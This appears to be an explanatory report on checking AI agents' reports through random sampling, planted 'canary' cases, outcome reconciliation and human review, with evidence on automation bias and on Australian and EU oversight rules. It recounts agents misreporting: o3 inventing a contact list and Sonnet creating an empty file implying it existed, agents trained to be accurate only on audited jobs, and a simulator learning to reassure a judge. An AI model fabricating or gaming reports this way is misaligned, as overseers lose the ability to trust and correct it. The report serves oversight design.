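An overseer who checks 149 reports and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% are false. The same result is only weak evidence against rarer errors. If 0.1% of reports were false, the overseer would still find none about 86% of the time.

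Measuring the error rate takes more checks than finding one false report. With 149 checks and a true rate of 2%, the overseer would expect to find three false reports but could easily find one or five. Estimating the rate to within about one percentage point takes roughly 750 checks.

Sampling therefore suits fairly common errors that the organisation can survive. It would be a poor defence against a single disaster like Citigroup's $444 billion basket, where hard blocks did more good. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, recommends enforcing the most important limits on agents in the same way, through a small trusted mechanism outside the agent.

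### Why unflagged cases belong in the sample

A sample can also show how informative a warning is. In the invented example, 2% of jobs are faulty, and the reporter flags 90% of faulty jobs and 5% of sound ones, so it flags 670 out of 10,000 jobs. The overseer, who doesn't know these rates, inspects 200 flagged jobs and 500 unflagged ones, chosen at random.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
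| Jobs | 670 | 9,330 |
| Inspected | 200 | 500 |
| Faults found | 54 | 1 |
| Estimated faulty jobs in the whole group | 181 | 19 |
| Estimated sound jobs in the whole group | 489 | 9,311 |

The estimates scale up each group separately, with each inspected job standing for 3.35 jobs in the flagged group and 18.66 in the unflagged group. The reporter therefore flagged about 181 of 200 faulty jobs (90.5%) and 489 of 9,800 sound ones (5%), so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 18.

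The estimate for silence depends heavily on the single fault found among the unflagged jobs. If the overseer had happened to find three faults there, the estimated likelihood ratio of a flag would fall only to about 15, but that of silence would rise from 0.10 to 0.25. An overseer who wants to rely on silence needs to inspect many more unflagged jobs.

Many organisations would inspect only the flagged jobs, because those are the ones brought to their attention, and this can lead them to the wrong remedy. The tuned reporter, which flags 10% of faulty jobs and 2% of sound ones, would flag 216 of the 10,000 jobs, and only about 9% of those flags would be right. A manager who saw only the flags would conclude that the reporter raised too many false alarms and might adjust it to flag even fewer jobs. Inspecting 500 unflagged jobs would turn up about nine faults and show that the real problem was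 the faults the reporter missed.

### Planting cases with known answers

When 2% of jobs are faulty, an overseer has to inspect about 2,500 at random to find 50 faults. It is much quicker to plant 50 faulty jobs and count how many the reporter flags. If it flags 45, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

The tester should also plant sound jobs, since a reporter that flagged everything would catch all 50 faults. Testing the reporter on both faulty and sound jobs gives the two rates in the likelihood ratio. The overseer still needs a random sample to estimate the base rate, because the tester decided how many faults to plant.

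*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls planted cases "canaries" and suggests a version for agents. The tester deletes a file, asks an agent to summarise it, and checks whether the agent reports that it couldn't. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also suggests replaying real cases. People first judge the cases with plenty of time, and the organisation then compares their verdicts with what overseers catch under their normal workload.

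An overseer can test the whole channel at once by planting cases. The lawyer who asked a team of agents to check 500 supplier contracts could slip in ten that contain the risky clause. If the final summary mentions only four, the lawyer learns, without reading any of the agents' records, that they lost six warnings somewhere. A similar test at Knight Capital would have shown that nobody was reading the router's e-mails.

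### Comparing reports with outcomes

Overseers can check some reports by having a person count physical items. Suppose a shop starts the month with 400 items, receives 250 and reports selling 510. It should have 140 left. If a person counts 155, then 15 of the reported sales may not have happened, or staff may have failed to record some returns. Overseers can also check the bank balance, which comes from a different organisation.

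Where there is nothing to count, complaints and repeat contacts can serve the same purpose, though less reliably.

Totals can agree even when individual reports are wrong. If an agent reports ten sales that didn't happen and omits ten that did, the stock count will still match the reports. Comparing totals is therefore good for finding errors that mostly go in one direction, such as overstated success, and checking a random sample is better for finding errors that cancel out.

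### How these checks fail

Outcomes can arrive too late to be useful. If a help desk closes 500 tickets a day and customers take two weeks to complain about tickets wrongly marked "resolved", the desk will have closed 7,000 tickets before the first complaint arrives. With money laundering, the delay can be years.

A check can also fail because the checker relies on the same records as the reporter. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file whose name implied that it held the list. Other agents took the file as proof, and four agents spent four days searching for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Using models from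 different companies didn't help because the agents all consulted the same folder. A useful check would have needed evidence from outside that folder, such as a reply from one of the 93 people.

A predictable sample can miss every false report. Suppose an auditor always checks the largest tenth of jobs, and the agents report all of those correctly. The auditor finds nothing wrong, even though 2.2% of the other reports are false. Training could produce this pattern if agents lost points only for mistakes on large jobs. The auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the sample at random after the reports have arrived.

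Finally, the reviewer may be unable to judge the work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request for approval didn't give enough information to judge it. Some cases involved both problems. For instance, a request to run an installation script can look routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The maintainers of curl are better able to judge a report when it comes with a test they can run.

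### How well people review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. How often it causes mistakes varies greatly with the task and the reviewer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users for permission before taking certain actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless.

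Tests with dangerous commands are more revealing. Hyrax, a software blog, reports from Anthropic's data that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If people also refuse about 3% of harmless commands, they are 89% as likely to approve a dangerous command as a harmless one (86.4 ÷ 97), so an approval is hardly any evidence that a command is safe.

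An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A fair comparison should also include how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Anthropic reports that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and has made automatic review the default on several plans. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change, since it found that business customers who used automatic review completed about 25% more code changes.

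Other studies found lower error rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of members of the public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment didn't test whether people notice a problem the software left out, as overseers of automatic reports often must.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct judgement the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent. The 7% understates how persuasive bad advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

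The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

People may be less prone to automation bias when a task suits their expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts worked on tasks that suited their expertise. Of the nine that did, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while three gave experts realistic work and found much weaker effects. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

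### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the user stops reading closely. As the agent takes over the work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators are out of practice just when a rare failure requires their skill.

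The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident reports that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure this effect, but the simulator that learned to reassure an AI judge shows that training can reward reassurance.

The Claude Code test partly supports the claim about fatigue. The testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later, so the failure rate was already high before they had much time to tire. The decline happened within sessions, and a break might reverse it. For lasting loss of skill, the paper relies on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early results such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.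 None of this evidence directly measures how supervising agents for months affects people.

Claude Code's users review plans much more actively. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes the whole job before the work starts, so a user can more easily see whether it makes sense. The 39% rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right, but people who approved out of habit wouldn't reject so many plans.

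However, users tend to give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience but don't intervene much more often, according to an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder. In the study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users may have learned when they can rely on the agent, or they may be paying less attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so rising approval rates aren't good evidence of trust.

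Wikipedia's administrators and curl's maintainers have been reviewing automatic messages for some time, and both can still tell good ones from bad. They know the subject, have a definite decision to make and can check the evidence directly. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing about people who approve many small, obscure steps than about human oversight in general, although even experts like curl's maintainers have limited time for reviewing.

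Many of the paper's remedies would help in either case. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Organisations can plant errors and make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before approving.

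### What official bodies ask for

#### Australia's framework

The framework by Reid and colleagues comes closest to asking for evidence that oversight works. The Australian government commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and published it in August 2026. It covers agents within one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet.

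The framework suggests that an organisation whose agents outpace its reviewers set a maximum workload per reviewer. The organisation would track how long reviews take, how often reviewers overrule the agents and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, it would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The framework also suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in selected finished jobs and measuring their accuracy.

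These measures would produce most of the numbers that an overseer needs, but the framework "does not prescribe specific controls", so each organisation decides which to use. The checks are also harder when agents from different organisations interact, because each organisation normally keeps its own logs. An overseer would need an agreement with the other organisation to compare a report with what that organisation's agent did.

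#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 will be binding only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, a category that probably excludes many ordinary help desks and coding agents. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

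The duty has not started to apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification
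- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand the system and intervene, not just receive reports. But it doesn't require anyone to measure whether the reports distinguish good work from bad, or how many errors the overseer catches. A company could probably comply with a trained reviewer, a clear display and a stop button, without planting errors or sampling the cases the system didn't flag.

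For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly accept 9% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 0.8%. Two people who look at the same suggested match may well make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider a second check disproportionate.

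The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14. These could recommend planted errors or random checks as evidence that oversight is effective, but the article itself mentions neither.
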